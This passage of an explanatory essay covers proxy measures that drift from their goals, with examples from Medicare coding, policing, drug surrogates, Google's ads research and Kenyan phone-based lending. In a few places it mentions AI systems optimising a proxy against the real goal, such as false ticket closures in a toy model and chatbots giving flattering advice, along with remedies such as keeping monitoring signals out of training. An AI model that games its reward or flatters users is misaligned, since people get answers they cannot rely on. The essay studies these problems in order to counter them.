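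The coding estimate is disputed. MedPAC compares people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. If private plans' members are sicker than the people they are matched with, the estimate is too high. *MedPAC – with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5–2%. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) defends MedPAC's method as transparent and regularly reviewed.

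Studies using other methods support a large effect. One followed people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans and estimated the difference at 18.6% in 2021. Another used laboratory tests and medical records, which are harder to inflate than the diagnoses that plans submit. After adjusting for age and sex, it found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. But in the data that determine payment, private plans had reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. The same study also found more diabetes in private plans, so some of the extra diagnoses are real.

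### Fitting the formula on other people's records

CMS fits the formula on data from traditional Medicare, so private plans' reporting doesn't enter the training data and can't change the price of a diagnosis. The separation isn't complete, because some doctors in traditional Medicare now belong to groups that also gain from recording more diagnoses, but MedPAC finds that these groups have less effect.

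The plans still have an incentive to code more, and coding kept rising. One study cited by MedPAC estimates that the gap in coding between private plans and traditional Medicare grew from 10.1% in 2016 to 17.4% in 2021. In the toy model of the help desk, pay without retraining produced a steady level of false closures. Medicare's experience suggests that distortion can also grow without retraining, perhaps as organisations get better at finding what the formula rewards.

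Competition can add to the rise. A plan that records more diagnoses gets more money per member, which it can spend on extra benefits to attract more members. The 5.9% cut does little to discourage this, because it applies to every plan equally. After the cut, a plan still gets about $3,400 of the $3,620 for recording vascular disease.

Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new formula that removes or limits payment for diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. According to Georgetown CHIR's *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, coding fell most at the plans that had recorded diagnoses most intensively. But MedPAC (2026) cautions that the gap may change as plans adapt to the formula.

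CMS (2026) proposed refitting the formula for 2027 on diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, in place of data from 2018 and 2019. Both sets come from traditional Medicare, so the refit would have updated the payment for each diagnosis without using the plans' own coding. Patil and Schmidt report that CMS dropped the proposal to give the market "more time to adjust". CMS still decided to exclude diagnoses that come only from reviews of old records and have no link to a medical visit, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. Fiedler (2026) cites published estimates suggesting that such reviews had raised average risk scores by 1.8% as of 2021.

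If the formula were fitted on private plans' own records, the 4% overpayment in the 100-member example would disappear. Fitted to the records of a plan that had found all 20 cases, the formula would pay $10,000 per member plus $5,000 per case. But a plan that recorded only ten of its 20 cases would receive an average of $10,500 for members who cost $11,000. If other plans added ten false cases among healthy members to their 20 true ones, the payment per case would fall to $3,333. The average payment would still be right, but a plan that reported only its 20 true cases would lose $333 per member unless it exaggerated too.

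Using records from people outside the private plans has a drawback too. The formula predicts what a person with given diagnoses would cost, on average, in traditional Medicare, but people who join private plans tend to cost less. MedPAC estimates that in 2023 their spending in traditional Medicare would have been 9% below the prediction. Some of the $57 billion attributed to selection therefore arises because the formula is trained on one group of people and CMS applies it to another.

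### Which links have people observed?

Medicare's model uses recorded diagnoses to predict spending, which was also the label in the care-management algorithm. PredPol's algorithm, by contrast, uses recorded crimes to predict further recorded crimes.

| Role or link | Recorded crime | Recorded diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes, in English and Welsh forces | Not documented |
| Incentive | Pressure from managers, by officers' accounts | Yes, the plan's revenue |
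| Part of the model's training | Yes, as input and label | Only those from traditional Medicare, as input |
| Incentives change the records | Some forces admitted it, but nobody has measured how much | Measured, though the size is disputed |
| The changed records distort the next model | Only in simulations | Largely prevented |

The policing evidence also comes from different places, with admissions about targets in England and Wales, simulations using data from Oakland, and a trial in Los Angeles. If one force used both crime-reduction targets and predictive patrols, the errors might partly offset each other. The targets give staff a reason to record fewer crimes, while the patrols lead officers to discover more crimes where the software sends them. Total recorded crime could then stay flat while the records of where crime happens became less and less accurate.

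## How can one tell whether a proxy still tracks the outcome?

A proxy that tracked the outcome in the past may have stopped doing so, because people and models can find ways to raise it without improving the outcome. Organisations can check with several tests, which need different data and miss different problems.

### Five tests for drift

The most direct test compares the proxy with an audit measure, an independent measure of the outcome that doesn't affect anyone's pay and isn't used to train a model. The federal tests in Kentucky and the blood tests in the care-management study were audit measures. Each quarter, the help desk could phone 400 randomly chosen customers whose tickets it has marked resolved. If 82% say their problem is solved, the standard error is about two percentage points. A fall to 79% the next quarter could be chance, but a fall to 70% would almost certainly reflect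 a real decline.

The calls can mislead if customers with unsolved problems answer less often. Suppose 90% of customers with solved problems pick up the phone but only 45% of the others do. The company would then estimate that 90% of problems were solved when the true rate was 82%, and if the true rate fell to 70%, the estimate would fall to 82%. Both estimates are too high, but the company can still detect the decline as long as each group's answer rate stays the same. An audit measure can also measure something different from the proxy, which complicated the comparison in Kentucky.

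An analyst can also check whether the link between proxy and outcome weakened after the organisation began to reward the proxy, as Courty and Marschke did for job-training agencies. This requires records of both from before and after the change, and few organisations measure the outcome before they have a reason to worry. The test does not detect uniform inflation. If false closures add ten points to every agent's resolved rate, the gap between proxy and outcome grows but the correlation stays the same. The correlation can also fall without any gaming. In the additive model described earlier, if better training halves the spread in agents' real performance and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

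Where an organisation pays for reaching a threshold, an analyst can look for bunching, an unusual number of results just past it. This is the easiest test because it needs only the recorded results. Suppose 200 help-desk teams have a target of 90%. Based on a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the results, the analyst expects about 20 teams between 88% and 90% and another 20 between 90% and 92%, but finds 6 and 34. About 14 teams have probably moved their results from just below the target to just above it. They may have done so by fixing a few more faults, so the analyst should phone their customers before accusing anyone. The absence of bunching is only weak evidence that the proxy still tracks the outcome, because some incentives, such as payment for every closed ticket, have no threshold.

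To detect slow effects, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old system for months or years. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes such a group at Facebook, called a holdout. Its members see none of the changes that the company is testing, so Facebook can measure the combined effect of many changes over time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, who drew on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, list long experiments in which the early result had the wrong sign:

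| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts without some quality signals, including those against clickbait | Higher activity on most measures after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

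Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, launch decisions based on two weeks of results would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. But two months is too short to reveal an effect like Facebook's, and companies tend to end experiments early when the results are very good or very bad. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and say that reversals are more likely when a change affects content quality, where engagement is most likely to differ from what users value.

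Holdouts can also be misleading. If the company keeps updating the new system, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes, and nobody can tell which one mattered. A small holdout, like the social media experiments, also misses how creators respond to a change.

Finally, a company can ask users what they value. This can expose a gap between use and value, as it did in the Twitter audit. But people can only judge what they notice, and in the chatbot experiments they rated flattering advice highly. Users who answer may also differ from those who don't. Asking the holdout group and other users the same questions reduces this problem, unless the new system drives unhappy users away before the company can survey them.

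### When can a short-term measure replace a long-term one?

Companies can't wait a year to judge every change. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Medical researchers testing whether a drug saves lives have a similar problem, and they often use a quicker measure, called a surrogate.

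In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when this is justified. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the outcome as well. Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome. Prentice's main condition, in simplified form, is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, or this condition would be useless.

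Suppose 10% of patients with irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of those with regular heartbeats, and a drug cuts the share of patients with irregular heartbeats from 80% to 20%. If Prentice's condition holds, the death rate falls from 9% to 6%. But if the drug also has another effect that raises every patient's risk of death by six percentage points, the death rate rises to 12%. The drug still improves the surrogate, and patients with regular heartbeats are still less likely to die than those with irregular ones, whether or not they take the drug. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

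The best-known example involves encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppress ventricular ectopy, or extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, people with such rhythm disturbances were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved treatment because it improved heart rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) reports that the trial randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were already known to improve the proxy in these patients.

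After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The difference is about four standard errors, or about 37 more deaths than expected at the placebo rate. The investigators stopped both drugs early. They found more deaths from arrhythmia among treated patients, which the drugs were meant to prevent, but couldn't explain why, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991).

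Prentice's condition is hard to check in practice because researchers need data on the treatment, surrogate and outcome for the same people, which usually means running the long trial they hoped to avoid. Even with that data, the surrogate and the outcome may share a hidden cause, so *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that meeting Prentice's criteria doesn't guarantee a causal link between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome.

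### Why a correlation across users isn't enough

Hidden causes are a particular problem for companies that choose an early behaviour as a proxy because it predicts later retention. Suppose people with plenty of free time watch ten videos a week, and 80% of them are still using the site six months later. Busy people watch two videos a week, and 40% stay. Across the two groups, each extra video a week is associated with five more percentage points of retention.

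The site then introduces autoplay, which adds two videos a week to everyone's total. Going by the correlation, retention should rise by ten points, but autoplay doesn't give anyone more free time. Retention may not change, and it will fall if autoplay annoys people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden common causes of this kind lead analysts to overestimate long-term effects.

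Adjusting for what a company knows about its users may not solve the problem. For 21 months, Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of ads its listeners heard. Sigerson and colleagues report that when researchers estimated the long-term effects without using the experiment's random assignment, a range of statistical methods often gave biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign.

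### The surrogate index

A single short-term measure often captures only part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method uses one dataset that records the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, and an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures. The surrogate index is the expected outcome for a person with given short-term results *s* and background characteristics *x*:

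μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Analysts estimate this formula from the first dataset, apply it to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups. Suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.2-percentage-point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by five points and reading scores by three, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points.

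The method makes three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. The short-term measures together must satisfy Prentice's condition. The relationship between those measures and the outcome must be the same in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomised trial of a California job-assistance programme for people on welfare. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict this figure, using data from three other counties to build the index. The table compares their predictions with a simpler estimate, the average effect so far:

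| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect overstated the long-term one because the programme's benefits faded. With six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year result seven and a half years early. It did so even though Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, while the other counties emphasised training more. But the researchers knew the nine-year result, so they could see that six quarters were enough and three were not. An official with a new programme wouldn't know how many quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

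The index can fail when a new treatment works through a different path. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online shop that predicts sales from ad clicks. People click on informative ads because they are interested in the product. A clickbait ad attracts clicks without creating interest, so the index predicts sales that don't happen.

Suppose 10% of the people who clicked on past ads bought something. If a clickbait ad brings 500 clicks, an index based only on clicks predicts 50 sales. Adding time on the website helps. If half of the earlier visitors stayed for over a minute, and all the buyers were among them, the new index predicts one sale for every five visitors who stay that long. If only 25 of the clickbait visitors do, it predicts five sales, which is still too many if none of those visitors wants the product.

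Without evidence that Prentice's condition holds, the index is very weak evidence about the long-term effect. Athey and colleagues prove that if the condition may fail and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the two datasets alone are consistent with a long-term effect of any size.

### How Google measured users learning to ignore ads

Short-term revenue was an incomplete measure for Google's search business. Showing more ads raises revenue at once, but users who see poor ads may learn to ignore ads, which Google calls ads blindness. In a hypothetical example, extra ads raise revenue by 5%, and users then become 8% less likely to click on an ad. A short test would show a gain, but revenue would end up 3.4% lower than before (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

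*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning. Simply running an A/B test for longer didn't work, because the immediate effect of showing different ads was often much larger than the effect of learning and changed with the season and with other updates to the system.

Their first solution was to show both groups the same ads after the test. Any remaining difference in clicks must then come from what users had learned during the test. This gave reliable results but took months.

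To track users' learning as it happened, the researchers added a group that changed every day. They drew it at random from a large pool of browsers that normally saw the old ads, and showed it the new ads for that day only. They compared this group with browsers that had seen the new ads since the experiment began. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only users in the long-exposed group had had time to learn from them. If that group clicked on 4.6% of ads and the newcomers on 5%, the experience would have made users 8% less likely to click.

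The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly following the curve

change after time *t* = *L*(1 − *e*^(−*kt*))

where *L* is the eventual change and *k* is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten cases. Better ads made users more willing to click, and worse ads made them less so. In the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the researchers attribute the learning to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they led to.

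Google could measure these qualities immediately and use them to predict how users would eventually respond. It included the predictions in a new measure for judging experiments, so a change that raised revenue by showing worse ads no longer automatically looked like a success. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

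The model had few data points because each one usually took about three months to collect. It was also much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design. Internal slides from Google (2023), released in a US Justice Department case, say that predictions work for small variations in the short-term measures. The slides also say Google aims to "maximize long term revenue". The new measure was a better proxy for that goal, and it reflected users' satisfaction only as far as satisfaction affected their clicks.

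### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of experiments can check which short-term measures moved in the same direction as the long-term outcome. This avoids comparing busy users with idle ones, but chance differences between the treatment and control groups can cause a similar error. If the treatment group happens to include more people with free time, both its short-term engagement and its long-term retention will look better, even if the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments, these chance differences create a correlation between the estimated short-term and long-term effects.

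Correlated errors in the estimated effects can make a proxy seem to track the outcome better than it does. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with artificial data in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. The true effects on the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. An analyst who ignored the errors would find a correlation of about 0.53. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other, so that the same chance error can't affect both.

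Tripuraneni and colleagues instead estimate the errors and remove their influence with a statistical model. They then judge a proxy by the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect:

quality = *r* / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome. The signal is the variance of the true effect on the proxy between experiments, and the noise is the variance of the error in measuring that effect. The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has an *r* of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as signal, so its quality is 0.30. Proxy B has an *r* of 0.5 but a quarter as much noise as signal, so its quality is 0.45. In an experiment with 100 times as many users, the noise falls to a hundredth of its previous level, so A's quality rises to 0.87 and B's to 0.50.

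The researchers used this formula to find the best weighted average of three short-term measures, adjusting the weights to each experiment's size. They tested it on 307 experiments from a recommendation system, judging each set of weights on experiments they hadn't used to choose it. The agreement score counts experiments where the proxy and the long-term measure both gave a clear result in the same direction, minus those where they clearly disagreed, and is scaled so that 1 is the maximum:

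| Proxy | Experiments with a clear result | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted average | 18.1% | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Weighted average from an earlier method | 18.2% | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Measure 1 | 6.2% | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Measure 2 | 36.8% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Measure 3 | 16.6% | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new average did modestly better than the earlier method. Under the researchers' assumptions, a quality of 0.302 means the proxy and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier method and 50% for a coin toss. The proxy should do better when it gives a clear result, which is when a company is most likely to act on it.

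Simple proxies can also work well. Participants in the 2026 workshop said it is often hard to find a better proxy for a long-term measure than the same measure taken over a shorter period. For example, daily users in the first week can serve as a proxy for daily users at six months. Participants also found that managers were less willing to trust complicated indices because the indices were hard to explain.

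All these methods assume that new experiments resemble old ones. An index that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to ranking, and it can fail for notifications too once a team is trying to raise it. One participant described how a company might find that day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would break that relationship.

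## What slows or breaks the loop?

A company can weaken the loop by changing how it pays people, trains its model or judges the results, but every remedy has a drawback, and most leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

### Keeping one measure out of the loop

The simplest remedy is to keep an audit measure, such as the quarterly phone calls to customers described earlier. The calls can reveal false closures because marking a ticket resolved doesn't change what the customer says. At ten minutes each, 400 calls take about 67 hours a quarter.

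A patient survey provided a similar check on English emergency departments in the 2000s, when hospitals were under pressure to meet waiting-time targets. Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures showed 90% of patients were seen in less than four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of 21 points is a good reason to investigate. Some hospitals had kept patients queuing in ambulances, or had put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds.

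An audit measure loses much of its value once the company rewards good results on it. If agents earn a bonus for good call results, they will start asking customers to say yes when someone calls. If engineers train the model on the calls, it will learn whatever makes customers say yes, which could include persuading them that a fault is normal. Call results may still be a better proxy than ticket status, so switching to them could be worthwhile, but the company would then need a new audit measure. Some AI developers keep the signals they use to monitor a model out of its training for the same reason.

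Separation often fails because the more trustworthy the calls seem, the more tempting it is to use them for bonuses. It also stops feedback only through the link it removes. For example, Medicare does not use private plans' coding to set its payment formula, but the plans still gain from recording more diagnoses.

### Changing what people gain from the proxy

A smaller bonus gives agents less reason to game the resolved rate, but also less reason to work harder. In the toy model, halving new gaming halves the long-run share of false closures. The trade-off is worst when gaming is easy, because even a small bonus can then lead mostly to gaming rather than harder work.

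Another approach is to reward several measures. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank used measures covering three time horizons. Several measures should be harder to game at once, but only if they require different tricks. Essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states measured sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar, yet it gave high scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

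Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several measures into a single score. But a bonus is a single sum, so someone still has to decide how much each measure counts. Ridgway raised this objection in 1956. Thomas and Uminsky give examples from two companies but no results from before and after the change at either one, so the examples illustrate the advice but don't show whether it works.

A company can also keep its criteria secret or choose them at random. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, cite work by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort when workers have several tasks. For example, an agent might have six hours to divide between tickets and writing up recurring faults. At the end of the day, the company tosses a coin to decide which of the two tasks to pay for, at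 $10 an hour. An agent who spends all six hours on tickets gets either $60 or nothing, while one who spends three hours on each task gets $30 for certain. Both choices average $30, so an agent who dislikes risk will divide the day evenly.

An agent who doesn't mind risk gains nothing by dividing the day between the tasks and will do whichever is easier. The company also has to measure both tasks, so a lottery can't protect work that nobody can measure. Keeping the criteria secret also prevents people from checking whether a decision about them was fair and from learning how to do better.

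Organisations can also replace measures periodically as they become less informative. In *The Performance Paradox* (1994), the organisational scholars Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argue that scores on a performance measure tend to converge as it is used, so the measure loses its ability to separate good performance from bad. This can happen because people get better at the work, because they learn to improve only the number, or because poor performers leave. If every agent resolves between 97% and 99% of tickets, the rate is little help in identifying who is good at the job, even if every closure is genuine. Meyer and Gupta expect organisations to respond by adopting new measures that are only weakly related to the old ones.

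Replacing a measure makes it harder to compare results over time, and nobody yet knows how well the new measure tracks the outcome. It also leaves the old records unchanged, so if the help desk drops its resolved-rate bonus but keeps training its model on old tickets, the model will keep recommending the manual.

Finally, managers can use their own judgement. A supervisor who reads a sample of tickets will notice customers giving up, which the resolved rate doesn't show. Judgement can also protect honest people from being compared with inflated results. If one teacher cheats to raise pupils' test scores, the next teacher's honest results can look like a decline. Thomas and Uminsky note that schools have penalised or even fired teachers in this position.

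Supervisors can also be biased. Frankel and Kartik describe a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel in which stronger incentives leave the firm with worse information about its workers because of a supervisor's favouritism. People also can't correct what they don't notice. In the care-management study, doctors' decisions about whom to enrol corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

### Changing what the model learns

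Better labels can have a large effect because they stop the model from spreading old errors. Changing the label in the care-management algorithm removed most of the measured disparity, and in the toy model, removing half the false labels cut the long-run share of false closures from 40% to 8%.

The help desk wouldn't need to check every ticket. If it made 200 follow-up calls for each of its two standard replies, it would almost certainly find that offering a call with an engineer solves more problems than sending the manual, because the real difference is 15 points and the standard error would be under 5 points. The follow-up calls would now supply training labels, so the desk would need a separate set of calls for its audit.

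An organisation can make some decisions at random to learn about cases it would otherwise never observe, which better labels can't help with. In the earlier lending example, 190 of the 200 applicants the bank approved repaid, but the bank didn't learn whether the 800 it refused would have. If it lends to a random 80 of those 800, about 48 will repay. Each of the 80 represents ten refused applicants, so the bank gives each a weight of ten, and the 48 repayments count as 480. Its estimate of the repayment rate among all applicants becomes (190 + 480)/1,000 = 67%, which is correct, instead of the misleading 95%.

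The lottery in this example leads to about 32 defaults. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of more than four points, because each of the 80 loans counts ten times. Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of selection, so it fails if loan officers quietly refuse the riskiest people the lottery picks. Random decisions are unacceptable in some settings, such as when they would withhold a treatment that doctors know is effective.

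Developers can also limit how hard a model optimises its proxy. Karwowski and colleagues calculated that, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when a further change in behaviour raises the proxy at less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within that angle of the proxy would begin to fall.

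In the earlier example, a support agent works a six-hour day, a fix takes two hours and a quick closure takes one. The count of resolved tickets rises fastest if the agent adds fixes and quick closures in equal numbers, while the number of solved problems rises fastest if the agent adds only fixes. Those directions are 45 degrees apart, so the rule's threshold is 0.71. Once the day is full, replacing fixes with quick closures raises the count at only 0.32 times the original rate. That is below the threshold, so the rule stops the agent at two fixes and two quick closures, before the number of solved problems falls.

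If the manager had assumed an angle of at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.26, and the agent would have gone on replacing fixes until none were left. Even with the correct angle, the rule results in the agent solving only two problems in a day that had time for three fixes.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It is therefore most useful when avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result. If developers underestimate the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

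Another way to limit optimisation is to choose at random from several good options. Thomas and Uminsky mention one such proposal, the quantilizer. For example, a quantilizer could pick at random from the top-scoring tenth of the replies that experienced agents might write. If one reply in 1,000 has a very high score because of an error, a model that always picks the highest score will send it whenever it appears. A quantilizer will send it at most 1% of the time. However, its replies will be less good on average, and the method depends on having a safe set of replies to start from.

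### Giving manipulable data less weight

People can still react to the finished model under all these training remedies. Frankel and Kartik concluded that when people can manipulate data, a decision-maker who can commit to a rule should give that data less weight than prediction alone would justify.

In their model, a person's observed score is

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where η is the natural score, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and γ is the person's ability to game. The number *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives it. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile. Because γ varies, the decision-maker can't tell whether a high score comes from a high η or a talent for gaming.

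Frankel and Kartik illustrate their result with a weight of 1 before anyone games the score, 0.7 after repeated retraining and 0.6 at the optimum. A lender that sets credit limits from a phone-based score would see almost exactly this pattern if η has a variance of 1, *m*γ has a variance of 0.875 and the two are independent. The average squared error is then

(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first term is the error from giving the score too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. After people respond, the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + 0.875β²).

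| Weight on the score | How the lender chose it | Best fit to the resulting data | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitted to data from before anyone gamed the score | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | Retrained until the weight stopped changing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | Committed in advance | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0 | Ignored the score | 1 | 1 |

Retraining would move the weight from 1 to 0.53, then 0.80, then 0.64, and eventually to 0.7. In performative prediction terms, 0.7 is stable, while the optimum is close to 0.6. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.7 hardly worsens the fit, because 0.7 fits the existing data best. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the score more informative, so the lender gains overall.

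The lender will find it hard to keep its promise to use 0.6, because its analysts will see that 0.76 fits the latest data better, and each retraining will move the weight back towards 0.7. Competition makes this harder still. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that uses credit data less than its competitors do puts itself at a disadvantage. A search engine that dominates its market can commit more easily, while a market with many banks might need government intervention.

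The result depends on people differing in their ability to game the score. If everyone raised their score by the same amount, the lender could subtract that amount. Frankel and Kartik also treat all manipulation as pure gaming and consider only the accuracy of decisions, not the burden of gaming on people. If a higher score reflects real improvement, giving it less weight could discourage that improvement.

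### The Kenyan field experiment

Lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide whom to lend to. They usually keep their rules secret, and they retrain their models when borrowers learn to exploit them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day. The paper tests whether a model can anticipate such manipulation.

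Researchers working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded how people used their phones but not what they said or wrote. They used a survey to collect each person's actual income and other characteristics. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions.

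In some weeks, participants received no incentive, which revealed their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour. For example, it paid 3 shillings for each text message sent in the evening. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to manipulate. They also discussed with participants how to manipulate phone use, to imitate what people might learn over a longer period.

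In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app predicted that they had a high income. Other versions rewarded them for appearing intelligent or appearing to be active phone users. The researchers randomly assigned participants either a standard rule or one designed to account for manipulation. They also randomly varied whether participants saw the formula and a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn.

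Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, give the two rules for income. A positive number is the payment for each action, and a negative number is the deduction:

| Weekly behaviour | Cost of manipulation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.591 | +0.625 cents | +0.542 cents |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 cents | −0.107 cents |
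| Texts received | 0.038 | +0.065 cents | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 cents |

In the model, a behaviour is expected to change by the payment for it divided by the cost of manipulating it. For a typical person, the standard rule should therefore lead to about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035) but only one more call (0.625/0.591). The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls and gives much less to texts.

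People who saw the formula for income made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, but the standard errors were 9 and 15, so the evidence for either change is weak. People who didn't see it tended to change in the wrong direction, making fewer calls and sending more texts, though these estimates were also noisy.

The next table gives the typical error in dollars across the predictions of income, intelligence and phone activity:

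| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to manipulate | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Incentive, formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Incentive, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to manipulate, but its error was about 13% lower when people knew the formula. Björkegren and colleagues (2025) estimate that disclosure worsened the standard rule's performance by 23% and the robust rule's by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier draft by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), gave 17% and 6%. The exact figures are uncertain, but disclosure hurt the robust rule less in both versions.

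This is unusually good evidence for a remedy, because the researchers randomly assigned the rules, registered their design in advance and tested both rules on people with money at stake. But anticipating manipulation can only preserve whatever signal a proxy already has, and phone use was a poor guide to income. The three-behaviour model explained less than 2% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same would have raised the error by only about 1%. Nobody could have manipulated a flat payment, so it might have done better than either disclosed rule.

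The method is also expensive, since the researchers needed months of paid experiments to estimate how hard manipulation is. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report asking people hypothetical questions instead. Their model predicts that a robust rule based on the survey would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement from one based on the experiments for income, but none of it for intelligence. They didn't test the survey-based rules on participants.

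Retraining may not be a safe substitute. In a simulation from the 2025 version, the standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 on its training data to about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the latest data lowered the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200, and it kept alternating between the two. The robust rule's error was about 7. The researchers chose the numbers to make manipulation very damaging, so the simulation shows that this failure is possible, not that it is typical.

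### Who chooses and reviews the measures?

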